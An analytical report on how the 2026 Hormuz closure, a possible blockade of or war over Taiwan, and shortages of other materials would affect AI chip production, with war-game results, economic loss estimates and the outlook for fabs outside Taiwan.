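Iranian strikes on Ras Laffan, the industrial city where Qatar liquefies its gas, cut the country's potential helium exports by about 14%. That alone would have removed only about 4% of world supply. The closure of the strait reduced supply far more because it stopped nearly all of Qatar's remaining exports. Some helium prices almost doubled within weeks, and in late March Air Liquide, one of TSMC's main suppliers, warned of tighter supplies worldwide. The company planned to send helium from other regions and draw on its underground storage in Europe.

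Other producers then exported less helium. Russia restricted exports in April, and China banned them temporarily on 10 July, a sign that China expected the shortage to last, according to Hsiao's *China's temporary helium export ban* (2026). Together, the two countries had supplied about 9% of Taiwan's helium. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas company, raised its helium prices by more than 30% on average from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026).

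The United States, the world's largest helium producer, filled much of the gap. By mid-July it had become the leading source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). It had supplied only 4% of Taiwan's helium the year before. The change took less than five months, but it replaced one dominant supplier with another, and Wang (2026) points out the danger of this in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*.

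TSMC also needed less new helium than it would have a few years earlier. After a shortage in 2021 it installed more equipment to capture and clean used gas. It now recovers up to 80% to 90%, according to data that the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research gave Simorre. Suppose a fab has enough helium for 20 days without recycling. If it recovers 80%, it loses only a fifth of what it uses, and the same stock lasts

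20 ÷ 0.2 = 100 days.

At 90% recovery, the helium would last 200 days. Recycling can't replace new supply forever, because the fab loses some gas in each round. At 80% recovery, only 11% of the original helium remains after ten rounds (0.8¹⁰). But recycling gives suppliers months to find new helium, and the fab needs much less of it.

Chipmakers can also pay more than most other buyers. They use perhaps a quarter of the world's helium, so even without Qatar's output the world produced far more than they needed. Helium is a tiny part of the cost of an accelerator, so doubling the price of helium would hardly change what TSMC charges. A company making cheap chips for cars can spare less money and may have no equipment for recycling helium. Liu Pei-Chen, a semiconductor analyst at the institute, said in April that small chipmakers already faced slower deliveries and lower profits.

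### The strait and Ras Laffan in December

Several forecasts of a quick recovery were wrong. In June a person with knowledge of the matter said the undamaged plants at Ras Laffan could reach full output within a month, according to gCaptain's *QatarEnergy Ready to Restart LNG Output, Reach Current Capacity in One Month* (2026). Three months later Saad al-Kaabi, the head of the state company QatarEnergy, acknowledged that Qatar was still producing very little LNG, according to Asian Oil and Gas' *QatarEnergy's LNG Expansion Faces Delays from Hormuz Crisis* (2026). The plants could restart quickly, but Qatar could not ship the LNG out. It later extended the suspension of shipments to Asian and European customers into November and early December, according to The National's *Qatar extends LNG force majeure as Hormuz disruption threatens winter supply* (2026).

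At the start of December, about eight ships visible by transponder crossed the strait each day, 6% of the pre-war average of about 138. EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) attributes these figures to the Joint Maritime Information Center. The Washington Institute for Near East Policy counted 33 attacks on commercial ships in November.

The count overstates the loss of oil supply because it misses ships that switch off their transponders, the radios that report a vessel's position. *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists* (Tan, 2026) reports that Gulf producers were still exporting oil this way in September. For LNG, al-Kaabi's statement about Qatar's output is better evidence, and it confirms that supply had almost stopped.

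In the latest timetable, given on 5 December, al-Kaabi said that two damaged LNG production units, which account for 17% of Qatar's output, should return between mid and late 2029 (Varghese, 2026, *First North Field East LNG train due in first half of '27*). QatarEnergy will keep extending its other suspensions depending on events in the strait. Al-Kaabi expected the undamaged plants to resume normal operations within weeks if the strait reopened, though some industry executives were less optimistic.

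New plants should ease the LNG shortage sooner than the repairs. QatarEnergy and ExxonMobil's Golden Pass plant in Texas shipped its first cargo in April and will produce 18 million tonnes a year when complete, more than Qatar's damaged units did. QatarEnergy also plans to open new units in Qatar in 2027, but some of their equipment can't get through the strait.

CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* (2026) reported in October that the helium shortage was also continuing. That month the US Department of Energy added helium to its list of critical materials, which gives producers access to more federal finance. New sources take time to develop, so the listing will do little to increase supply in the next few months.

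### Whether chip output fell

| Warning or forecast in 2026 | What had happened by early December |
|---|---|
| Taiwan could run out of gas (March) | CPC found replacement cargoes, and TSMC's revenue kept rising |
| Helium would become scarce (March) | Prices rose sharply, and some suppliers rationed customers |
| Repairs at Ras Laffan would take three to five years (March) | About three years, with a return in 2029 |
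| Makers of cheaper chips could run short if the crisis lasted into late 2026 (April) | Some pressure on small chipmakers, but no confirmed closures |
| Undamaged LNG plants could be at full output within a month (June) | Qatar still produced very little in September |

TSMC's results are the best evidence that the closure did little harm to AI chip production. Wafers started in March left its fabs around June or July, so its record third quarter includes chips made entirely after the strait closed. Because customers would have bought every extra wafer, any lost production would have reduced revenue. Higher prices could have offset a 1 or 2 per cent fall in production, but not a 10 per cent fall. In April, TSMC told Simorre that it saw "no significant impact at this stage".

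The evidence for South Korean memory is less clear. SK Hynix said in March that it had enough helium in stock and "almost no chance" of being affected, but it had an interest in reassuring its customers. The memory makers' high profits since then don't show whether they lost output, because memory was already scarce and a loss of output would have raised prices and profits further.

Hayes, a chemist outside the industry, told Marketplace in November that she had heard of no company closing a plant. She wouldn't necessarily know, and a chipmaker could slow some machines without announcing it. Polar Semiconductor, a small chipmaker in Minnesota, said that one of its three helium suppliers had restricted deliveries. If the shortage gets worse in 2027, small chipmakers like Polar will probably lose production long before TSMC does.

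### Neon, gallium and rare earths

Chipmakers had been through a similar shortage in 2022. Many lithography machines, though not EUV ones, use lasers filled mostly with neon. Ukrainian companies purified about half of the neon that chipmakers used, much of it from Russian steelworks. Russia's invasion stopped the two main producers, in Mariupol and Odesa. The price of neon in China rose about tenfold, but no large chipmaker had to close a fab.

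Chipmakers had prepared for a loss of neon supply since 2014, when Russia's annexation of Crimea raised neon prices. They had larger stocks, and equipment makers had reduced the amount of neon each laser needed. New supply also came quickly, because large steelworks already have plants that separate air into its gases, and producers in China and South Korea could add equipment to collect the neon. By October 2022, SK Hynix was buying about 40% of its neon from South Korean producers. Helium is harder to replace, because air contains too little of it and a new source usually requires a suitable gas field.

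China makes about 98% of the world's raw gallium, but its export controls did not stop production of AI chips. It began to require export licences in August 2023 and banned sales to the United States from December 2024 to November 2025. The price outside China more than doubled. Manufacturers use gallium mainly in radio chips, power electronics and lasers, while an accelerator's logic dies are made of silicon. A shortage could delay the power supplies and optical links used with accelerators, but only after stocks ran out.

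Rare earths show that an embargo can stop a factory quickly. In April 2025 China restricted exports of seven of these metals and the magnets made from them. Within weeks carmakers were running short, and Ford closed a plant in Chicago for about a week in May. Fabs use rare earths in polishing materials, and chipmaking machines contain rare-earth magnets. A long embargo would probably delay new machines before it stopped existing ones. In October 2025 China announced wider rules, with special scrutiny of rare earths for advanced chips, but in November it suspended them for a year in a truce with the United States.

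An embargo by a government that controls almost the entire supply of a material is also harder to get around than the loss of Qatar's gas. In 2026 Taiwan could buy from any supplier outside the Gulf with gas to sell, whereas a government imposing an embargo can choose which customers to cut off and punish companies that resell to them. But an embargo is easier to reverse than damage to an LNG plant, because officials can start issuing licences again in a day.

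### What decides whether a lost input stops production

A fab stops if its stock runs out before a replacement arrives. Taiwan's LNG reserve could fill the gap left by Qatar for about 35 days, and CPC found new cargoes in less time than that. TSMC could easily store only a few weeks of helium, but recycling made each week's supply last much longer. Neither gas had a practical substitute in the fabs or the gas-fired power stations, but a fab could still keep running if other suppliers had enough to sell.

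The number of other suppliers matters more than the size of the one that fails. Qatar provided 86% of Taiwan's helium but only 30% of the world's, and the remaining 70% was enough for companies willing to pay. China supplies 98% of the world's gallium, so if that supply were lost, too little would remain for even the richest buyers. Only stocks, recycling and new production could then help, and new production may take years.

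All of Taiwan's replacement supplies in 2026 came by sea. The government now wants more American LNG, with reported targets for 2029 ranging from 15% to 25% of imports, and CPC and Taipower are working to triple capacity at their LNG terminals and storage sites. These plans reduce the danger from another war in the Gulf, but they would help much less in a blockade of Taiwan, which could stop American, Australian and Qatari tankers. The gas reserve would then have to cover all of Taiwan's LNG use instead of a third of it, and would last about 12 days.

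## What a blockade or war would do to Taiwan's chip production

Taiwan got through the closure of the Strait of Hormuz by buying fuel and helium elsewhere. China could cut off all of the island's suppliers at once by stopping ships bound for Taiwan. Under a complete blockade, the fabs might keep working for up to two months, because Taiwan stores coal and the government would probably give chipmakers priority for electricity. Chip deliveries could end much sooner, on the day flights stopped. In a war, attacks on the power grid could halt the fabs within hours, and some might never reopen.

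The table gives rough estimates for each case, from the mildest to the most severe.

| Scenario | First effect on the fabs | When chip output falls | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and inspections | Late ships, dearer insurance | Probably not at all | None needed |
| Quarantine | Less gas and coal | After about two months, if few ships get through | Weeks to months |
| Complete blockade | Finished chips can't leave if flights stop; fuel, memory and chemicals run short | Between the third and ninth week | Months |
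| Missile strikes | Power cuts and damaged machines | The same day | Months, or years after a direct hit |
| Invasion | All of these, and staff stop work | The same day | Years, if at all |

### Harassment and the drills of 2026

In June 2026 China began what it calls "law enforcement" patrols off Taiwan's east coast. Two months later Taiwan's navy and coast guard held their first joint drill in escorting a merchant ship through a blockade, according to MarineLink's *Taiwan Holds Anti-Blockade Naval Drill* (2026). They took the ship to ports on the east coast, but Taiwan's LNG terminals are on the west coast, so escorting gas tankers would be harder.

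China held a much larger exercise in early November without announcing it. AsiaOne's *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes a senior Taiwanese security official as saying that China massed more than 100 navy and coast guard vessels at one point. That was more vessels than in Justice Mission 2025, its last named exercise against Taiwan. The forces practised attacks on other militaries and on cities. Ships came from China's northern, eastern and southern commands, which suggested to the official that China was rehearsing both a blockade and wider operations in the western Pacific. About 70 vessels were still at sea on 13 November.

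The official was anonymous, and Taiwan's government has an interest in drawing attention to the threat. But Joseph Wu, who heads Taiwan's National Security Council, publicly gave similar details of the deployment. China described its aircraft carrier's voyage as routine.

Patrols and drills can delay ships and raise insurance costs, but a fab with several weeks of chemicals in stock can wait a few extra days for a delivery. They matter to chip buyers mainly because they shorten the warning before a real operation. Bloomberg Economics (2026) notes that China's frequent military activity near Taiwan could disguise preparations for an attack. Chinese companies had weeks to stockpile memory before the American controls of December 2024, but AI companies might get no such notice before a blockade.

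### Quarantine

In a quarantine, China's coast guard would stop and inspect ships bound for Taiwan and call this law enforcement. Unlike a quarantine, a blockade is an act of war, as Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, explained in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025). The distinction would affect how other governments responded, but the effect on the fabs would depend on how many fuel ships arrived.

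*Lights Out?* (Cancian 2025) gives the most detailed public estimates. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel at CSIS, and two colleagues ran 26 war games set in 2028. They defined four levels of force for China, from boarding ships to a wider war, and four for the other side, from Taiwan defending only its own waters to American attacks on the Chinese mainland.

In 21 of the games, CSIS staff fixed both levels and played through 20 weeks. For each week, they used models to estimate how many merchant ships were willing and able to sail, how many got through, and how much electricity Taiwan could generate with the fuel that arrived. In the other five games, outside experts could escalate or negotiate as they wished, over three to five weeks of game time.

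In the game closest to a quarantine, Chinese coast guard and militia vessels boarded ships without opening fire, and Taiwan kept its forces in its own waters. Only 13% of merchant ships reached the island, and electricity fell below half of demand by the ninth week. When Taiwan's navy and air force attacked the boarding vessels, they destroyed most of them within weeks. Electricity never dropped below 61% of demand, and conditions returned to normal by week 14. China would have had to give up or send its navy, so this result is a poor guide to how a real confrontation would end.

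China could choose a milder blockade, such as restricting a single port or letting fuel through. This would probably leave chip production unaffected. China has a reason to be selective because its own factories use Taiwanese chips. A fab that never lost power could carry on as before once the restrictions ended.

### A complete blockade

Cancian and his colleagues also calculated what would happen if nothing reached Taiwan. Gas would run out first, and electricity would fall to 73% of its normal level in the third week. The government would cut power to other industries and protect chipmaking. Coal would run out in the ninth week, electricity would drop to 24%, and almost all chip production would stop. Oil would last until week 21.

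Two extra weeks of fuel and a rationing plan would delay these effects by several weeks, with chip production falling by half in week 12 and most economic activity stopping by week 18. A third version of the calculation was based on Taiwan's plans to replace coal and nuclear power with gas and renewables. In that version, the electricity supply reached crisis level in week 7 because gas is hard to store.

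Taiwan's fabs might stop earlier than in the main calculation, which included a nuclear reactor that Taiwan closed in May 2025. Coal and renewables generated only 48% of the island's electricity that year, so the first drop in power could be deeper than in the study, unless coal stations ran harder and used up their fuel sooner. The model also represents electricity as a quantity that officials can divide between users, but fabs need steady voltage too. A grid without its gas-fired stations would be more likely to have short power cuts like the one at Yokkaichi. Chip output could then fall in the third week instead of the ninth.

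TSMC uses about 9% of Taiwan's normal electricity supply. If that supply fell to 24% of normal, the government could keep TSMC fully powered only by giving it more than a third of what was left, while homes had power for 12 hours a day. TSMC's suppliers would need electricity too. In the model, chip and electronics makers lose 44% of their electricity when the island's supply falls to 40% of normal, and 92% when it falls to 20%.

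### Why flights matter more than fuel at first

The study assumes that planes could still carry chips out of Taiwan and some chemicals in. Chips are light enough for this. A silicon wafer weighs about 130 grams, so TSMC's monthly output of advanced wafers weighs

325,000 × 0.13 kg ≈ 42 tonnes,

which is little more than one load for a large military transport plane, though packing materials would add to it. Fuel is far too heavy. CSIS calculates that about 860 flights a day could keep the population alive, with electricity at perhaps a fifth of its normal level. Planes would therefore be able to take out finished chips for as long as the fabs ran, but they couldn't bring in enough fuel to keep them running.

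If China stopped flights as well, AI companies would lose most of their usual buffer, because about six months' worth of chips is normally in production and nearly all of it would be on the island. Buyers would receive only the accelerators that had already left Taiwan, such as those in server factories in Mexico and the United States. These would probably last some weeks.

The packaging plants would soon run short of HBM, most of which comes from South Korea. TSMC could keep making logic wafers and store them. If the blockade ended after eight weeks, TSMC could then package those wafers, so much of the supply would be delayed rather than lost. But packaging capacity was already short in 2026, so TSMC would need many months to clear the backlog.

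Other inputs would probably last longer than the electricity. With recycling, a few weeks' supply of helium would last several months. Chipmaking machines also need spare parts and regular work by foreign engineers, many of whom would leave or be unable to enter Taiwan. Machines would fail one by one, but a fab can lose a few before it has to stop.

If a complete blockade lasted 26 weeks and the fabs stopped at the start of the ninth week, TSMC would lose 18 weeks of production, or about four months. After the long interruptions in Texas and Japan, fabs needed one to six months to recover. A similar recovery time would bring TSMC's total loss to five to ten months of production. The world's stock of AI chips would end up about that far behind trend if chipmakers could not add capacity in the meantime.

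### What made the difference in the war games

The table shows how much electricity Taiwan had in some of the 20-week games.

| China's actions | Response | Electricity, as a share of demand |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks ships with submarines and mines | Taiwan fights alone | About 80% for six weeks, then a third by week 10 |
| The same | Taiwan fights alone, with ships and crews arranged in advance | Nearly 100% for seven weeks, then about 80% |
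| The same | US forces join in near Taiwan | 100% from week 7 |
| Attacks convoys with all its forces | US forces escort the convoys | About 80% on average for 13 weeks, then 100% |
| Also bombs Taiwan and bases abroad | US forces fight only near Taiwan | Zero in week 5 and never above 10% afterwards |
| The same | The same, with a hardened power grid | 47% in the worst week, 100% by week 20 |

American intervention usually restored the fuel supply, but with heavy losses. In the convoy game, the two sides lost hundreds of aircraft, and China destroyed about 200 merchant ships. Without American forces, a well-prepared Taiwan kept most of its electricity but lost more than 1,000 ships and had only 26 left at the end. American weapons and intelligence, the kind of help Ukraine has received, made little difference.

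Even the successful defences would have interrupted chipmaking. In the convoy game, electricity fell to 35% in the worst week, a level at which chipmakers in the model lose more than 44% of their supply. Specialised LNG tankers were the hardest ships to find, so gas stayed scarce after other cargo had begun to arrive.

The games are better evidence about fuel than about politics. Some of the experts who played China knew the country well, but none came from there. In two of the five open games, the players escalated to attacks on the Chinese mainland, Japan and Guam. In two others, they found or discussed a compromise. Five games are far too few to estimate how likely each outcome is.

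### Missile strikes and invasion

Missile strikes would first affect the fabs by damaging the power grid. In the wargame where China bombed the grid and American forces stayed near Taiwan, fuel and other cargo eventually arrived, but the grid was too damaged to use the fuel. Hardening the grid made a large difference in that game because Cancian and his colleagues assumed it would halve the damage from each attack and double the speed of repairs. They acknowledge this may be too optimistic.

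Fighting could damage the fabs even if nobody aimed at them. Taiwan is densely built, and Bloomberg Economics notes that many military targets are close to industrial areas. It also expects cyberattacks and severed undersea cables, either of which could interrupt a fab's utilities. Lee's figures for the 2024 earthquake show that even slight movement can break furnaces and wafers. A fab with intact machines might recover within months of regaining power, but one that had lost dozens of EUV machines would have to wait years for ASML to build new ones.

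An invasion would probably begin with such strikes and continue with a blockade. *What a Taiwan war would mean* (Dobell, 2026), which summarizes an assessment by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, reports that China's military plans for a quick victory. Bloomberg Economics thinks a war with American involvement could plausibly last a few months. The halt in chip production would outlast the fighting. Engineers may flee or refuse to work, and whoever controlled the island would need foreign companies to start supplying it again.

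### Whether the fabs would survive

Some American strategists want Taiwan to threaten to destroy its own fabs. In *Broken Nest* (2021), published in the US Army War College's journal, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris argued that such a threat would help deter China by making the island less valuable to it. Taiwan's leaders have rejected the idea. The threat is hard to believe, because carrying it out would ruin Taiwan's own economy after deterrence had failed. It may also deter little, since China's leaders want Taiwan mainly for political reasons.

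Disabling the chipmaking machines remotely would be less drastic than destroying them, because they could work again if Taiwan won the war. Bloomberg News reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could remotely shut down EUV machines if China invaded. The report relied on unnamed sources, and neither company has published details.

The fabs might fail even if nobody destroyed or disabled them. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would make them inoperable because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told legislators the same year that this dependence made destroying the fabs unnecessary. This is the most convincing of the arguments, because it requires only that foreign suppliers stop helping. The speed of the collapse is less certain. A captured fab might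 run for weeks or months on the materials it had in stock, and lines for older chips could last longer because China has more experience with the equipment.

China could capture working fabs most easily if Taiwan surrendered before much fighting, but it would still need the workers and their unwritten know-how. In *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, Baram Sosis expects a war to destroy much of Taiwan's chip industry and doubts that China could get TSMC's employees to cooperate afterwards.

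The first months would be the same for AI companies elsewhere in all these cases, because no chips would leave the island. The condition of the fabs would affect how soon supply returned and who received it.

### Estimates of the economic loss

Published estimates of the first-year loss range from about 2% to 15% of world output. They differ mostly because of different assumptions about how much fighting there would be and how many factories would stop for lack of chips.

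The lowest estimate comes from the research firm Rhodium Group, which in 2022 studied a blockade without lethal force. It described its figure as a minimum because it left out many knock-on effects. Vision of Humanity's estimate for a blockade is slightly higher, with China and Taiwan bearing more than half of the cost. Bloomberg's estimate for a blockade is about 5%, which Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) compares to the financial crisis of 2008–09. The highest estimate is Cancian's, extrapolated from a 2016 study by the American research organisation RAND that covered only American and Chinese losses.

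| Estimate | Scenario | Loss in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group | Blockade without lethal force | About $2 trillion, or 2% |
| Vision of Humanity | Blockade | $2.7 trillion, or 2.8% |
| Bloomberg | Blockade answered with sanctions | About $5 trillion, or 5% |
| Bloomberg Economics | War between the US and China | $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% |
| Cancian, from RAND | Severe war lasting a year | Perhaps 15% |

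Bloomberg Economics explains its method in the most detail. Industries that use chips directly produce 5.3% of world output. In its blockade scenario, production falls by 60% in advanced electronics and by 30% in industries that use older chips, such as carmaking. The direct loss is therefore between

0.3 × 5.3% ≈ 1.6% and 0.6 × 5.3% ≈ 3.2%

of world output. The rest comes from lost orders for other industries, higher tariffs and falling share prices. In the war scenario, trade between the United States and China stops completely, shipping in East Asia is badly disrupted, and the effects last for a full year. South Korea loses 23% of its output, Japan 14.7%, China 11% and the United States 6.6%. If every industry that needs chips stopped altogether, the world would lose more than 15%.

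A study that the Semiconductor Industry Association commissioned in 2022 projected a worse outcome for the United States, with an 11% fall in American output, Tom's Hardware reports. The study is confidential, so outsiders can't check its assumptions. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in January 2026 that losing Taiwan's chip capacity would be "an economic apocalypse", according to a New York Times investigation in The Spokesman-Review.

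These estimates understate the effect on AI compute. Bloomberg Economics assumes that the world would lose 62% of its most advanced logic chips, but it defines "advanced" broadly, and Taiwan's share of finished AI accelerators is much higher. A financial crash would also leave AI companies with less money, so fewer of them might be able to pay for new chips, even from factories outside Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics warns that the crash could be worse than its model predicts because share prices depend so heavily on optimism about AI.

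### Who would lose more compute

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the West would suffer more than China from losing Taiwan's chips. Sosis is less sure, noting that China also relies on Taiwan for much of its compute and that the United States already has far more chips. The two views are compatible because the first is mainly about the supply of new chips, while the second gives more weight to chips already installed.

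American companies would lose far more new chips than Chinese companies. The world added roughly 30 million H100 equivalents in 2026. If the United States received 72% of them, as it has since 2022, it got about 22 million. If China received 5% to 10%, it got between 1.5 and 3 million. Huawei's output was less than 4% of Nvidia's, or at most about 0.8 million.

TSMC's first fab in Arizona could replace part of the American loss. At its planned 20,000 wafers a month, it would produce 240,000 a year, equal to 60% of the logic wafers that the four largest designers used for the chips they shipped in 2025. But those wafers would need packaging, and nearly all packaging capacity is in Taiwan. If only a tenth of the packaging capacity used in 2025 were available, the industry could make about 1.3 million H100 equivalents a year, not much more than Huawei's output.

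In the first year, the American supply of new chips might fall by more than 90%. China's would fall by roughly half to three-quarters if Huawei kept up its production, which it might not manage without foreign memory, equipment and parts. Sosis also expects the United States to stop selling chips to China and to crack down on smuggling during a war. Chinese developers would probably also lose access to most rented American chips.

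The United States has far more AI chips installed than China. At the end of 2026, the United States had about 36 million H100 equivalents, if its share was 72%, while Chinese companies owned about 2.5 million. The table shows how long China would need to catch up after a war if the United States added no chips and neither side retired any, with China starting from 0.8 million new H100 equivalents in the first year.

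| Growth of China's chip output | Time to match the American stock |
|---|---|
| None | About 42 years |
| 25% a year | About 11 years |
| Doubling every year | Between five and six years |

The American lead in compute would therefore probably outlast any shortage of a few years. The lead in AI models could shrink much sooner, because Chinese developers have stayed within about seven months of the best American models with far less compute. The advantage from installed chips also depends on the data centres surviving. Sosis warns that governments might attack each other's fabs and data centres if they came to see AI as decisive during a war.

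A settlement could help China more than a war would. Sosis thinks the United States might loosen its export controls, or even give China access to TSMC's technology, to end a blockade. A tenth of the AI chips made in 2026 would be about 3 million H100 equivalents, almost four times what Huawei produced that year.

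## How long it would take to replace Taiwan's output

If Taiwan's fabs stopped for good, chipmakers elsewhere would probably need four to six years to match Taiwan's current output of advanced wafers. Samsung and Intel already have technology close to TSMC's, but they have far fewer fabs and get fewer working dies from each wafer. AI companies could recover sooner than other buyers, because they use only about a third of the advanced wafers and can pay more for those made elsewhere.

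### Fabs outside Taiwan

In late 2025 TSMC made about 325,000 wafers a month at 5 nm and below, almost all of them in Taiwan. It has since expanded 2 nm production there. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026) puts 2 nm capacity at about 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, though other estimates reach 140,000. Taiwan's total is therefore about 400,000 advanced wafers a month.

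| Site | Process | Wafers a month | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 4 nm | About 20,000 | In production since late 2024 |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | Perhaps 30,000 | Production due in the second half of 2027 |
| Samsung, South Korea | 2 nm and older | No reliable figure | In production |
| Samsung, Taylor (Texas) | 2 nm | 50,000 (goal) | Trial production; full production due in 2027 |
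| Intel Fab 52, Arizona | 18A, Intel's rival to 2 nm | Up to 40,000 | In production |
| TSMC Kumamoto, first fab | 16 and 28 nm | 55,000 (plan) | In production |
| TSMC Dresden | 16 and 28 nm | 40,000 (plan) | Under construction |

Capacity figures for TSMC's Arizona fabs are uncertain. According to the encyclopedia article *TSMC Arizona*, the first fab began at 10,000 wafers a month and is planned to reach 30,000. PolicyRisk's *TSMC Fab 21 Phase 2 (Arizona)* gives the second fab a target of 50,000 (30,000 at 3 nm and 20,000 at 5 nm). The 5 nm part looks like the first fab's capacity, so 50,000 is more likely the total for both. That roughly agrees with TrendForce's *Intel Fab 52 Reportedly Rivals TSMC Arizona Phase 1 and 2* (2025), which rates Intel's plant at about twice TSMC's first fab and about equal to the two TSMC fabs combined.

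The four American plants could together make about 140,000 advanced wafers a month by 2028, roughly a third of Taiwan's present capacity. Most of that output already has a buyer. TSMC's first Arizona fab is making more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). If each chip covers about 1 square centimetre, Apple's order takes around 14,000 wafers a month, or about 70% of the fab's estimated 20,000. Intel uses Fab 52 mainly for its own processors, and Samsung is equipping its Taylor fab to make chips for Tesla.

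TSMC's plans for Arizona are much larger. The company told Reuters that its total investment there remains $265 billion, including $100 billion it added in July, GeekRadar reports. President Trump put the total at $365 billion at the groundbreaking for the fifth fab on 4 December, and some news reports counted a new $100 billion. *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (James, 2026) reports that the July addition will pay for at least four more fabs as well as packaging plants. The third fab should reach volume production by the end of the decade, and the fifth has no public date.

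Even when TSMC has finished all the fabs it has announced, only about 30% of its capacity at 2 nm and below will be in Arizona, according to the City of Phoenix. Taiwan is also expanding quickly. Borecraft expects capacity for 2 nm and its successor, A16, to grow by 70% a year through 2028. From 90,000 wafers a month, that would reach

90,000 × 1.7² ≈ 260,000

by the end of 2028, almost twice what the four American plants could make at all their advanced nodes. A shock in 2028 would therefore leave more output to replace than one in 2026, despite the new fabs abroad.

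The plants in Japan and Germany would do little for AI at first, because accelerators need newer processes than they use. TSMC's planned 3 nm fab in Kumamoto could help later, but TrendForce reports that the company's chief executive has said the schedule depends on customer demand.

### Packaging outside Taiwan

There is no public figure for the share of TSMC's Arizona silicon that goes back to Taiwan for packaging, but for AI accelerators it is probably close to 100%. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Arizona* reports that Nvidia and TSMC still relied on Taiwan for advanced packaging when they made their first Blackwell wafer in the United States. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, an essay by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, says that Arizona's chips in general also rely on Taiwan for this step.

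Phone chips need simpler packaging, which more companies can do. According to the encyclopedia article, Apple's Arizona chips go to a plant in nearby Peoria owned by Amkor, an American packaging company. This probably describes a plan, because Amkor was still developing the campus in September 2026 and had said in 2025 that it expected production to begin in early 2028.

Amkor has since enlarged the project and now plans to spend about $12 billion on 93,000 square metres of clean rooms, almost three times the area in the first phase. Nvidia is helping to pay for American packaging with a $1.5 billion prepayment to Amkor (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*). TSMC has signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S*). TSMC also began early work on its own Arizona packaging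 plant in 2026.

Intel could help sooner. It packages chips in New Mexico and Malaysia with EMIB, which joins dies through small silicon bridges instead of one large base. Microsoft was the first company to commit to EMIB publicly, according to *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026). But a designer can't send an accelerator made for CoWoS to an EMIB plant without redesigning the package and testing it again.

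If Taiwan's output stopped in 2027, packaging would probably limit the supply of accelerators for the first year or two. After that, wafers would probably be the tighter limit. TSMC increased its CoWoS packaging capacity almost fivefold in two years, and no company has ever expanded advanced logic capacity that fast.

### Taiwan's export rule and the American investment terms

Under Taiwan's "N-2" rule, as officials described it in late 2025, TSMC's fabs abroad must stay at least two generations behind the best process in Taiwan. TSMC plans to start making A14 chips, the generation after 2 nm and A16, in 2028. AMD intends to use A14 in Arizona, but neither company has given a date. The rule could delay that work for years, depending on how officials count generations.

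The rule has little effect on AI chips today, because Nvidia's current accelerators use 4 nm and 3 nm processes that TSMC has taken to Arizona or is installing there. It matters more for long-term recovery. The engineers who develop each new process work mainly in Hsinchu, so fabs in Arizona could keep making existing chips after the loss of Taiwan but would have trouble moving to the next generation.

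American trade policy encourages companies to build fabs in the United States. In January 2026 Taiwan agreed that its companies would invest at least $250 billion in chipmaking, energy and AI there, and that its government would guarantee another $250 billion of credit. In return, the United States lowered tariffs on Taiwanese goods. While a company is building an American fab, it can import chips equal to up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying chip tariffs. Once the fab is built, the limit falls to 1.5 times its capacity.

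These terms reward companies for building in the United States, but they don't require TSMC to close anything in Taiwan. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, said the aim was to move 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to America. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called that impossible. TSMC's plan is closer to her view. It would put 30% of the company's newest capacity in the United States, at an unstated date.

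### Moving a design to another foundry

Nvidia could shift 4 nm chips from Tainan to Arizona without redesigning them, since TSMC runs the same process in both places. Nvidia would still have to test chips from the new line before selling them. Moving to Samsung or Intel would take much longer, because the chips would need a new physical layout.

Tesla's AI5 chip for self-driving shows how long it takes to add a second foundry when a company prepares in advance. Tesla ordered versions from both TSMC and Samsung. In July 2026, several months after the TSMC version, the Samsung version reached tape-out, when the designer hands the finished files to the foundry (Shilov, 2026, *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry*). Samsung will make its version at its Taylor fab on its 2 nm process (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*).

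Few accelerator designers have made such preparations. According to Patel, almost nobody makes AI chips at Samsung except Nvidia, which uses it for a specialised chip called the LPU. A company starting from nothing would need more than a year for the layout, three to four months for the first wafers and several months for testing. It might receive large deliveries after about two years, or later if the first version had a serious fault. Tesla's next chip, AI6, is already about six months behind schedule because a test run on Samsung's 2 nm line was delayed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined*.

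### Building and equipping new fabs

A new fab usually takes two to three years to build, but TSMC can build faster in Taiwan. It plans to start production at another 3 nm fab in Tainan in the first half of 2028, less than two years after Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reported the project.

Arizona has been slower. TSMC announced its first fab there in May 2020 and began volume production about four and a half years later. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company finished the second building in 2025 but was not due to start moving equipment in until the fourth quarter of 2026. Volume production should begin within a year of that.

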